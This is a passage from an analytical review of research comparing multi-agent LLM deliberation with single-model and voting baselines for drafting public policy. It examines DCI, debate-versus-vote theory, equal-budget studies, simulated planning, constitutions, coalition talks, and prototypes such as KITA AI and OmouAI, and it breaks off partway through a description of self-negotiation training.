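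DCI did best on hidden-profile tasks, which require combining information from different perspectives. This was the only area where it beat the single model, by 0.31 with an interval from 0.12 to 0.49, and that interval is fragile because it comes from five tasks. Prakash calls DCI's 9.56 on these tasks the highest score of any system in any area, but the single model scored 9.60 on tasks where new evidence arrives late.

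The published algorithm also gives every agent the same problem. The pieces of information may belong to different perspectives, but no agent seems to have held facts that the others lacked, so extra computation could explain the gain. Testing that would require giving a single model the same token budget as DCI, enough for roughly 31 drafts and one further call to read them all. None of the baselines used nearly that much, so the hidden-profile result doesn't show whether the deliberation justified the extra computation. The overall result doesn't have this weakness, because the single model did better with far fewer tokens.

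Prakash removed parts of DCI one at a time to find out which ones matter. The group scored 8.61 without the four roles, 8.32 without the message labels, and 8.33 without the staged procedure. All three scores are above the full system's 8.24, though none of the differences is statistically significant. However, each reduced version did only 25 tasks, which Prakash doesn't identify, while 8.24 is the average over all 45, including the routine ones, on which DCI scored very poorly. If the 25 contained no routine tasks, the fair comparison is probably with a figure near 8.60. In that case, removing the roles made almost no difference, while removing either of the other parts lowered the score by almost 0.3 points. Either way, there is no evidence that the roles improved the answers.

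Mixing models may improve quality more. With two Gemini agents and two GPT-4o agents, DCI scored 8.71 on five architecture tasks, up from 8.13 on ten. This is about the same as the single Gemini model's 8.73.

Two other judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored a sample of 20 answers, four from each method. Like the Gemini judge, both ranked the single model above DCI and put unstructured debate last. The gap between DCI and debate was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Claude, compared with 1.60 for Gemini. GPT-4o narrowly ranked self-consistency first. No people scored any of the answers.

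### Risks, dissent and what the baselines had to write

In a second argument for DCI, Prakash says the scores miss what deliberation is good at. According to the session logs, the agents brought out competing interests, questions of fairness and practical barriers on policy tasks that single models treated more superficially.

The counts in the same study, however, favor the single model. Across all 45 tasks, its answers listed an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections, compared with 4.3 and 3.8 for DCI's. A longer list can be shallow, but the judge also scored the single model higher for identifying risks, 9.42 against 8.84. These findings and the earlier ones could both be true if the agents raised good points during the session but left them out of the final text, as Wan and colleagues' groups did with many critical facts. Prakash mentions that the final synthesis was sometimes less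 coherent than a single model's answer. A city publishes the rule, not the session log, so points that appear only in the log are of limited use to it.

DCI's strongest results concern dissent. It attached a minority report in 98% of cases and conditions for reopening the decision in all of them, while every baseline scored 0% on both. However, DCI's last stage builds a minority report by design, and Prakash describes no baseline whose prompt asked for one. The single model received instructions to reason carefully and a structured format for its answer. The 98% therefore shows that DCI works as designed, but leaves open whether a single model could write a minority report if asked. Testing that would have taken an extra paragraph in the prompt and a few hundred tokens.

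A minority report from a real exchange may be worth more than one a model makes up on request, but I think that depends on whether the dissent has a source other than the prompt. When four copies of one model play thinking roles, the dissent is as much a product of the prompt as a paragraph of imagined objections would be.

### Picking the best of several drafts

Before paying for models to deliberate, a city could ask for several independent drafts and keep the best. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this option with three kinds of deliberation on 270 questions with researched reference answers, running everything three times. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, the larger GPT-4o read all five drafts in one prompt and picked one.

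Kaushal and Singh's "best single" baseline uses five drafts from five models and a sixth call to choose among them, so the study has no condition in which one model answers alone.

| Method | How it chooses among the five drafts | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single | GPT-4o compares all five | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o-mini ranks them without knowing who wrote which | 3.2% | 6,323 |
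| Rubric | An agent scores each draft on several criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Debate | A defender argues for each draft, then GPT-4o decides | 13.8% | 15,884 |

The test's design probably explains much of these enormous gaps. GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answer and judged which method's answer was better, so it was often confirming its own choice. The debate, where GPT-4o also had the last word, did best of the three alternatives, which fits this explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, used to check GPT-4o's judgments, agreed with them in 68.4% of cases, but it had also written one of the five drafts. Although every question had a reference answer, the main result is a win rate rather than the share of correct answers.

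The win rates are also hard to interpret because Kaushal and Singh describe separate contests between each method and the baseline, yet the four rates add up to 100%, as they would if each question had one winner among four. If so, a method with no advantage would win about 25% of the time, and the debate's 13.8% is less poor than it would be in a two-way contest.

The cost figures are easier to trust. Debate used about two and a half times as many tokens as the baseline. Kaushal and Singh write that every form of deliberation cost more, although blind ranking used slightly fewer tokens. All three methods choose among drafts without rewriting them, so the study doesn't show whether the city inspectors' objection would have led to a better clause on booking data. It does support considering a capable model that reads all the drafts side by side as a serious alternative to an elaborate selection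 procedure.

Other evidence on selection procedures is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites experiments in which voting did 13.2% better than other decision procedures on reasoning tasks, while consensus procedures did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks.

### Why talking may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. In some runs, five agents answered a question independently, which allows a majority vote. In others, they debated for two, three or five rounds before voting. The study used seven benchmarks and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

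Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from the published scores that, averaged over all of these, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, two rounds of debate reached 71.5%, and a vote without any debate reached 74.7%. Comparing debate only with the single agent would show a gain of 4.5 points, but voting without debate scored 3.2 points higher than debate.

Part of debate's early reputation may come from how software extracted the agents' final answers. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

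They explain the results with a model of how agents change their answers. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. It then reads all the agents' answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

Suppose five identical agents each give the correct answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After a round, every agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. On average, three of the five answer correctly, so the expected weights are 3 + 3 = 6 for the correct answer and 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrong one, and the chance is still 60%. If four agents answer correctly, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%, but across all possible rounds the changes average to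 zero. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Voting, by contrast, helps immediately. If five agents are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, one round of discussion before the vote lowers that to 66.7%, because the agents then tend to make the same mistakes.

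The proof holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents that start with different beliefs generally don't, although their pooled belief can still be a martingale if they all read one another and their total weights are equal.

Real models follow the theory only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over five rounds as essentially flat. That was true on most benchmarks, but on formal logic the accuracy of agents running on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, the same model got 81% of questions right working alone, while the debaters averaged 54% in the first round that the paper reports. The theory expects average accuracy to stay the same, so it doesn't explain a drop of that size.

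Choi and colleagues also tried to bias debate toward correct answers. When they prevented every agent that had found the correct answer from changing it, average accuracy rose above 82%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. A practical version, in which agents sometimes copied the previous majority, raised the Qwen groups' accuracy from about 73% to 76%, still below the 77% reached by a plain vote without debate.

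Later theory shows that the martingale is a special case. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) that gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents report their confidence and that confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training a model to criticise what it reads in a debate. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that the pattern depends on the model, with debate adding little to voting for Qwen2.5-3B but giving a lasting gain for Qwen3-4B.

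A simple calculation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi may explain why results vary so much. If each round of discussion corrects 20% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right, debate helps models whose initial accuracy is below 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, and harms stronger ones. At these rates, a group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%.

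### When no answer is correct

The martingale argument tracks the agents' belief in the correct answer, but its arithmetic doesn't require the answer to be correct. It therefore also applies to rental rules, which have no correct answer. If five identical agents each favour the 90-night cap with a probability of 60%, discussion leaves the expected probability at 60%, though a particular group may drift towards the cap or away from it by chance. Officials who run the group only once may mistake the result of this drift for a reasoned conclusion.

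Voting is not justified here either. It helps on mathematics problems because it magnifies a slight tendency to be right, but on a policy question it magnifies the tendency to choose whichever option the model favours. If each agent has a 60% chance of choosing the cap, the cap is almost certain to win once there are enough identical agents, and counting alone has produced the apparent consensus.

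Two assumptions fail more completely. The model has a fixed list of answers, whereas useful criticism adds new ones. For example, nobody had proposed exempting spare rooms until the hosts' agent objected. Choi and colleagues suggest counting free-form answers with similar meanings as one answer, but this still treats debate as moving between existing positions, not writing a new one. The agents in a policy group are also meant to differ, and the researchers warn that the theory may not apply to agents with different prior beliefs.

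Their own experiments give little guidance on this. In one, agents with different professions instead of different values (a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer) answered 272 medical questions. Their best debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions. On mathematics problems, a similar group did better by voting than by debating. In another experiment, agents wrote summaries of 30 news articles. Word overlap with a reference summary rose from 0.276 for the best single agent to 0.283 after three rounds of debate, but word overlap would barely reflect whether a by-law had become fairer or easier to enforce. In the benchmark closest to a value judgment, models predict which of two replies people found more helpful and less harmful. Both small models scored close to 50% with or without debate, which is what guessing would achieve.

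For policy work, then, the martingale result is a reason to be careful about interpreting agreement between agents, but it doesn't show whether critique improves a text. *Can LLMs deliberate?* goes further and argues that benchmarks with verifiable answers can't assess deliberation on contested normative questions at all. *KITA AI* (2026) criticizes debate research for treating disagreement as something to resolve by majority vote. Its own system, built for policy deliberation, reports a failure to converge as a result in its own right.

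### Equal budgets

Prakash's single model outperformed the group with a fraction of the tokens. Studies that equalise the budget address the harder question of whether a group uses the same computation better than a single model does.

Tran and Kiela tested five group designs on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The single model averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8% with 1,000 tokens, and 42.6% and 42.0% with 10,000. On average, groups did better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either system to reason properly. Debate was the most consistently strong group design, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set it beat the ordinary single prompt at every budget. That lead shrank when the researchers told the single model to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering.

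In one group design, a planner splits the question into steps for a chain of agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain correctly answered 72 questions that the single model got wrong, but got 124 wrong that the single model answered correctly. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, so it sometimes found an answer that the single model had missed, but it also strayed from the question more often. A group of agents drafting policy might likewise consider more affected parties but produce a less focused text, though nobody has tested this with Tran and Kiela's method.

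The chain, which divides the work into steps, overtook the single model when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead. A large consultation file with many off-topic submissions resembles the second case more than the first.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared results across nine published studies. Groups of agents did worse than baselines that drew several samples or had a similar budget, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They did worse on average in eight of the nine studies. The exception is a 2026 paper by Wunderlich and colleagues, who varied the computing budget and concluded that multi-agent reasoning uses it more efficiently. Groups had beaten a single direct answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they tied or lost once the baseline could draw several samples. In a separate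 experiment with equal tokens, debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average when open-weight models had the same maximum budget under each method, whereas some other controlled tests favour the simpler method. Debate corrected many wrong answers but changed nearly as many correct answers to wrong ones.

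Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested groups on hidden-profile questions, which split the evidence among the agents, a case that the proof about shared material leaves open. The debaters beat a set of independent samples with a smaller budget, but they did worse than a placebo group whose messages had mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four choices. If a city gives the vacancy survey only to the tenants' agent, it can't assume that the other agents will make good use of what that agent reports.

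Stronger models may not give groups an advantage over a single model. When Tran and Kiela ran a series of Gemini versions without a token limit, better models improved both methods, and the single model usually kept a small lead over the chain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also cites work by Kim and colleagues (2026) on tasks with tools, where the benefit of a group levelled off once a single agent got about 45% right. Both findings come from tasks with correct answers, so they may be weak evidence of how well a model can turn an objection from the neighbours' agent into a workable clause.

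*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of control to public policy. It gives every method the same dated evidence about a policy and the people involved, then compares a single model that reasons about all the actors together with separate agents for each actor, tested with and without communication between them. Each method predicts who a policy will affect and how they will respond, and the researchers can check those predictions against what happened. A good result would show that agents can predict how hosts will react to a 90-night cap, but it wouldn't show whether they can draft the cap.

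## Rules and plans written by groups of agents

Several research teams have built groups of agents that draft documents a government might write, such as a land-use plan, a constitution or a coalition agreement. These tasks are closer to drafting a by-law than exam questions are. Few of the teams compared their group with a single model, and those that did worked on city planning in early 2024.

### Land-use plans and simulated residents

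Zhou, Lin and Li (2024), in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, had agents plan the redevelopment of two Beijing districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each with 42 vacant plots. A planner agent first gave every plot one of eight uses, such as school, clinic, office or park. The researchers created 1,000 resident agents per district, whose ages, education and family sizes followed census statistics, and added agents for vulnerable groups such as elderly people living alone. In each of four neighbourhoods, a local planner agent asked residents for their objections, let them argue with one another and revised the plan. The chief planner then corrected anything that broke the city's requirements, such as too few hospitals.

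Four scores, each from 0 to 1, measure the finished map. Service is the average share of land-use types within 500 metres of a resident's home, and ecology is the share of residents within 300 metres of a park or open space. Satisfaction is like service but counts only the three to five types each resident agent named as its most urgent needs. Inclusion is the satisfaction score of the vulnerable groups.

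| | Service | Ecology | Satisfaction | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, planner alone | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Huilongguan, after discussion | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| Dahongmen, planner alone | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Dahongmen, after discussion | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.794 |

In this direct comparison, discussion improved three of the four scores in both districts. The ecology score fell, probably because the new facilities took up green space. But the satisfaction score was based on needs listed by the same resident agents who advised the planner, and the planner working alone received no input from them. A fairer test would include a tally of the residents' needs in the single planner's prompt.

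Zhou and colleagues also report that their system surpassed human experts on satisfaction and inclusion. In their results, the planner alone beat the experts on all four scores in both districts, so the discussion wasn't needed to surpass them.

A companion paper, *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou and Jin, 2024), comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion. It used the same two districts and a "fishbowl" format, in which 50 residents speak in each round while the others listen and then receive a summary. In one control arm, the residents gave their opinions separately and the planner received only a summary. Satisfaction and inclusion were 4.1% to 6.3% lower in that arm than with discussion, and lower still when the planner worked alone. These figures are averages of five runs, reported without a measure of how much the runs varied.

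In Huilongguan, more rounds of discussion also raised satisfaction, from 0.738 with one round to 0.787 with three, but a fourth brought no further gain. Zhou and Jin credit the longer discussion with balancing the residents' opinions. However, each round draws a new sample of 50 residents, so the planner consults up to 150 over three rounds, and hearing from more people may have contributed to the gain.

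Together, the two papers make the comparison with human experts look weaker. Both describe a team of eight professional planners from the UK and China, but the experts' inclusion score for Huilongguan is 0.714 in one paper and 0.475 in the other.

### Constitutions from agents with different values

Studies of rule-writing have mostly classified the text or counted votes, because a written rule has no distances to measure, as a map does. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified the text in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*. They built communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, and asked each community to write its own constitution.

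The agents' values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The researchers used 84 ethical dilemmas to give agents their values, rather than naming a value in the prompt. A model wrote a story in which the agent faces a dilemma, a second model removed implausible stories, and the agent then reflected on its story and described what it valued. Some agents received one value and others two neighbouring ones, such as achievement and power. Some communities mixed values from around the circle, some shared one broad orientation, and a control group had no assigned values.

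The agents first chatted freely for 25 rounds. Each then proposed two rules on its own, and the agents commented on one another's proposals. They did not vote on the proposals, merge them or rewrite them. A community of 30 therefore produces 60 rules, some of which may contradict each other, and a city that used this method would still have to write its by-law.

Huang and colleagues sorted the rules by political philosophy. They called a rule Rousseauian if it stressed harmony and inclusion, Lockean if it stressed individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbesian if it stressed order and hierarchy. In the control group, nearly 90% of the rules were Rousseauian. When agents were assigned values, that share fell to 80.3%, and 15.7% of the rules were Lockean. Agents that valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbesian rules, which suggests that the profiles influenced what the agents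 wrote. The overall mix changed only slightly, though, since a shift of ten percentage points among 60 rules is six rules.

The broader claims are about "emergence", an index that combines the depth of the conversation, the quality of the rules and the community's resilience. Communities with balanced values scored highest, followed by those with one shared orientation and then the control group. Agents with two values proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules than agents with one. Going from 4 agents to 10 helped a lot, and going from 10 to 30 helped less. Huang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns with a plateau beyond about 30 agents, though the plateau is a guess because they tested no community larger than 30.

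The paper's results also conflict with its abstract, which says that extreme diversity makes a community unstable. The index rises steadily from no assigned values to fully balanced ones. The gain is smaller at the top end, which could support a claim of diminishing returns, but not one of instability.

It is also unclear how much the index reflects the rules themselves. The control agents mostly made polite small talk, while the agents with values discussed topics such as decentralised voting and blockchain. The researchers treat this difference as a sign of depth, but agents that have just received a story about their values will talk more about values. Huang and colleagues compared groups only with other groups, so their study can't show whether a single model asked for 60 rules from varied perspectives would have produced a similar list.

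### NomicLaw: propose, justify, vote

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents wrote and voted on rules for four legal dilemmas about AI, including a self-driving car collision and a symphony composed by a machine. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a new rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning rule earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned 5. The agents could see all earlier proposals, arguments and votes, so they could borrow from one another, but the procedure had no step for amending a rule.

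The mixed groups had ten agents, each running a different open-source model, and played every dilemma six times. The uniform groups had five copies of one model and played every dilemma once. In the mixed groups, agents cast between 3% (Gemma 3) and 44% (Llama 3) of their votes for their own proposals, with most models between 15% and 33%. In the uniform groups, the share reached 87% for Llama 2, 74% for Qwen 3 and 55% for Gemma 2.

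Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models suppresses self-voting. They may be right, but the groups also differ in size. An agent that votes at random picks its own proposal 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% of the time in a group of five. This difference is far too small to explain Llama 2's 87%, but it matters for the less extreme cases. Group size also matters when comparing how often agents voted for someone who had voted for them, which was 16% in mixed groups and 45% in uniform ones.

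One of the differences they report comes entirely from group size. Edge density, the number of votes cast as a share of all possible links between agents, was 0.11 in mixed groups and 0.25 in uniform ones. The researchers interpreted this as denser mutual support among copies. But each agent casts exactly one vote, so edge density depends only on the number of agents, regardless of what they think of each other's rules. In the mixed groups, ten votes over 10 × 9 = 90 possible links give 0.11, and in the uniform groups, five votes over 5 × 4 = 20 links give 0.25.

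The arguments are better evidence that mixing models changes the content. In mixed groups, 30–40% of the reasoning about the self-driving car centred on harm, compared with under 10% for a case on discrimination. In uniform groups, harm rarely accounted for more than 15% of the reasoning on any case, and appeals to justice dominated throughout. Some of that variety is automatic, since ten models will argue in more ways than one model does, but a wider range of reasons could still help someone drafting a law.

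DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds, and a quarter of the rounds had no winner. Llama 2, the oldest model in the pool, came second with 16 wins, while the much newer Qwen 3 won two. Votes from other agents may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a rule. Nobody rated the winning rules, and the study did not test one model drafting alone. Hota and Jokinen plan to add amendments and have legal experts assess the rules.

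### Judging a rule by its effects

A rule can look complete and still have no effect. For example, the rental by-law might say precisely that bookings "stop automatically" after night 90, but they won't stop if no platform has to share its data. Conversely, a blunt sentence that reads badly can change what people do. Researchers need to put a rule into force somewhere to find out whether it works.

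Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, studied three simulated societies of six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B. In the gridworld, agents collect materials for building projects and can rob or attack one another. In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 15. But each contributed token returns only 1.5 / 6 = 0.25 to the agent that gave it, so an individual agent earns more by keeping its tokens. Agents can also punish another player, who loses 3 tokens for each token spent on punishment. In the trading game, agents swap goods without knowing what the others need. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has done worst.

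The researchers compared groups with no constitution, groups that wrote their own, and groups that were given a finished one. Groups that wrote their own started with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. The finished constitution came from an evolutionary search. Over 30 iterations, a model rewrote the rules, a program tested each version in the game, and the best versions became the basis for further changes.

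The search involved no exchange between agents, so it is closer to single-model generation than to deliberation, except that the model could test its drafts. The "deliberation" was also limited, because the researchers had switched off the debate stage and the agents voted without discussing the amendments. The researchers did not include an arm in which they gave one model the rules of the game and asked it for a constitution in a single prompt.

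The outcome measure is a stability score,

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where P is productivity, V the share of agents that survive and C the level of conflict. Each component runs from 0 to 1. With the evolved constitution, the public goods groups had P = 0.744, V = 1/3 and C = 0, so S = 0.372 + 0.1 = 0.472. The table gives the average of ten runs per condition, or 150 runs. Another 30 repeated the public goods game at the original multiplier, with very similar results, for 180 in all.

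| | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved constitution clearly did best in the gridworld and the standard public goods game, where agents gain from acting together. Deliberation beat having no constitution in the public goods game (p = 0.004), but its lead in the gridworld could be due to chance (p = 0.18). In trading, neither kind of constitution made a significant difference. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what two particular agents need, which general rules can't specify in advance.

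The comparison gave evolution an advantage, though. The search optimised the same score used in the comparison, and its prompt contained the formula for that score, while the prompts for proposing and voting on amendments did not. According to the appendix, the reported constitution also had the highest average over the ten random seeds used in the comparison. If the researchers selected it on that basis, its lead is somewhat inflated.

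The texts show that how a constitution reads can be a poor guide to its effects. The evolved public goods constitution has three short rules: contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who gave less, and announce that you will contribute fully. The best deliberated one requires contributions of 1% to 10% of a player's wealth, redistributes money when inequality passes a threshold, and sets up an emergency relief fund. It reads much more like legislation, and its rules are several times longer. Soumik found a bias toward longer text in some models, and a model judge with that bias might well prefer the deliberated constitution. But nothing in the game adjusts contributions or pays out relief, so the clauses that promise this had no force unless the agents chose to act on them. Of the 30 constitutions that agents wrote for themselves, 29 included an official penalty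 that likewise depended on the agents to carry it out.

### The missing punishment rule

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Niranjani and colleagues stress that none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed punishment, meaning a rule telling agents to give up some of their own payoff to reduce another agent's. Experimental economists have long known that such punishment can sustain cooperation. Niranjani and colleagues attribute its absence to a self-governing group's reluctance to sanction its own members.

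A simpler explanation may be the difference in prompts. The instructions for the evolutionary search listed punishment among the available actions, and a related prompt included a question about whether a constitution used it strategically. The prompt for agents' amendments did not mention punishment, although the agents saw the option while playing the public goods game. The trading game has no punishment action, so the ten groups that played it, out of 30, had little reason to propose a rule about punishment.

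Punishment may also have contributed little to the evolved constitution's success. According to the tables, no agent in any public goods run spent a token on it, so the punishment rule worked at most as a threat. The instruction to contribute 10 tokens might have been enough by itself. Running the game with only that instruction would have settled the question.

The productivity figures make the zeros look doubtful. Because the overseer removes players, the group plays only 180 of 240 possible player-rounds, which limits productivity to 0.75 when everyone contributes fully. If nobody contributed or punished, each player would earn 10 tokens instead of 15, for a productivity of 0.50. The groups without a constitution averaged 0.48, so something reduced earnings in those runs. Punishment would do that, and failed moves might too.

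### When conditions change

In the last row of the table, the evolved constitution falls from first place to last. With a multiplier of 0.75, a full pool of 60 tokens shrinks to 45, so agents would do better to keep their tokens. The evolved constitution's rule was still to contribute everything. Its score barely changed only because the measure divides the group's wealth by what full contribution would earn at that multiplier.

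Niranjani and colleagues conclude that deliberated rules adapt better. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier, whereas the evolved constitution came from a different game. The researchers didn't rerun the search under the new conditions, so they compared rules that a group could amend with rules that stayed fixed. An official working with a single model could also redraft a by-law once its effects became clear. For policy drafting, the result supports reviewing rules regularly more than it supports having a group write them.

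Judging a constitution by its effects requires someone to choose a score, and a different weight on conflict or survival could favour another constitution. The test also assumes that simulated agents respond to a rule as people would. An agent will usually obey an instruction to contribute 10 tokens, but a human host may exceed a 90-night rental limit.

### A coalition agreement compared with the real one

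In their simulation, mentioned earlier, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel reran the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They could therefore compare their agents' text with the one that politicians adopted.

Van Mulders and colleagues trained a separate version of Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto to argue as that party and reject neutral answers. During the talks, each agent looked up relevant passages in its manifesto. The agents for the three parties in the real coalition, N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, stated their positions, and a formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. The formateur ran on the model trained for N-VA, the largest party, because a model without this training had favoured the moderate parties in early tests. The agents covered all 22 policy areas of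 the Flemish government, and the researchers ran the simulation three times.

Another model, Qwen3.6, then compared each simulated provision with the adopted agreement and classified 9.9% as present, 35.9% as partly present and 54.2% as absent. Provisions on education matched the real text best, and those on finance and budget matched it worst. Many failures were made-up details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. About 22% of the provisions had no basis in either the manifestos or the parties' opening statements, and three quarters of those were absent from the real agreement.

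These figures are hard to judge because the study has no baseline. It could have compared them with an agreement drafted by a single model in one call from the three manifestos, or, more simply, with promises copied straight from the manifestos. Of the provisions in the simulated agreement taken unchanged from one party's manifesto, 53% were at least partly present in the real agreement, compared with 59% of those that combined several parties' ideas. Negotiation may therefore have added a little. Van Mulders and colleagues leave a comparison with untrained or merely prompted agents to future work.

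The grading also measures only how much of the simulated agreement appears in the real one, not how much of the real agreement the agents missed. No human expert checked the grades, and the scheme has no category for provisions that contradict the real text. The models also date from after 2019, so their training data may include the agreement or news about it.

Even a perfect match would show only that the agents can predict a political bargain, not that the bargain is good policy. If the real parties neglected tenants, an accurate simulation would reproduce that neglect.

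### KITA AI and OmouAI

Two prototypes from September 2026 are meant to show officials where people disagree. *KITA AI* describes a system that starts from a policy scenario and passes a growing transcript through three modules. In the first, which builds the roster of agents, a language model proposes which demographic differences matter and which value system each persona should hold, or the user decides both. For the rental rule, the model might propose age, income and housing status, and then create a low-income tenant who reasons from social justice. Later modules cannot add personas that the roster left out.

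The second module runs the debate as a formal game. Each agent states its proposal using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the principle that connects the two. Agents must quote the argument they object to, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The debate forms an argument graph, with arguments as points and objections as links between them.

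The system derives consensus from the graph using Phan Minh Dung's theory, in which an argument stands if every attack on it has been defeated. Suppose the tenants' agent proposes a 60-night cap and the hosts' agent objects that it will ruin people who let a spare room. If the tenants' agent replies that spare rooms are exempt and nobody challenges the reply, the proposal stands. If both sides keep answering each other, there may be no consensus, and the system reports that as a finding. However, an agent might fail to reply because its model overlooked the objection, and the graph would record this as a concession.

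The third module writes a report that assesses each surviving position under several value systems or indicators, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals, and gives the reasons behind it. The report serves a similar purpose to the minority reports in Prakash's system, but doesn't require naming a winner first. This approach also avoids a limit of Sela's AI Council, whose agents could only rank ready-made options.

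KITA AI's designers created two tests for it. The first, backtesting, reruns a past policy debate with web searches restricted to dates before the debate ended, and checks whether the system reproduces the outcome. Because the models may remember the outcome from training, the second test changes the original scenario and checks whether the proposals change with it. The study by Van Mulders and colleagues would have benefited from such a check. KITA AI's designers say they tried both tests, but they report no scores and don't compare the system with a single model.

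*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents OmouAI, a system in which the user joins the debate. The user enters a policy claim, picks the goals it should serve and chooses personas, which can be stakeholders, experts who argue only from evidence, or devil's advocates who only attack. The personas and the user then add arguments for and against the claim. A language model gives each persona's argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, while the strength of a user's argument depends on how confident the user says they are. The policy claim starts at 0.5.

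A fixed formula, which the user can choose from several, then calculates the claim's strength. With the DF-QuAD formula, a claim with a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an opposing one of 0.4 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. If the user adds an objection of strength 0.6, the two objections combine to 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76, and the claim falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.76) = 0.52. The calculation shows the user exactly why the verdict changed, and according to Vasileiou and colleagues, the formulas also guarantee that a user's intervention moves the verdict in the intended direction.

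Only the arithmetic is that precise. The starting strengths still come from a language model's judgment or a user's self-confidence, and a small change in them can reverse a close verdict. OmouAI assesses a claim that someone has already written, so the user would have to draft the 90-night cap and think of the spare-room exemption. Vasileiou and colleagues report no evaluation of the system, either against a single model or with real users.

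## Alignment: whose values the result reflects

OmouAI lets its user choose which goals a policy should serve. In most experiments the researchers choose, and they have measured quite different things as "alignment". Suppose the council asks for a rental rule that protects the supply of homes. A 30-night cap might fit that objective very well, but hosts, whom the council also has to win over, might reject it. The agents might also have settled on 30 nights because, after deliberating, they were more willing than a single model to ruin a few hosts for the sake of many tenants, which would be a moral leaning of the group that the council never requested.

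Fit to an objective, fit to an audience and moral leaning can change in different directions, so a gain on one doesn't prove a gain on the others.

### Training a model to negotiate with itself

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to resolve conflicts between values by having it argue with a copy of itself. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and from 1,100 dilemmas written by Gemini 3 Pro. In one, a hospital has to allocate its last ventilator, and in another a coworker takes credit for shared ideas. Training repeats the following steps:

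1. Two copies of the model receive the same dilemma and opposing personas. One might have to choose the cheapest option, for example, and the other to invest heavily in quality.
2. The copies take turns proposing solutions. To save memory, each sees only the last two turns.
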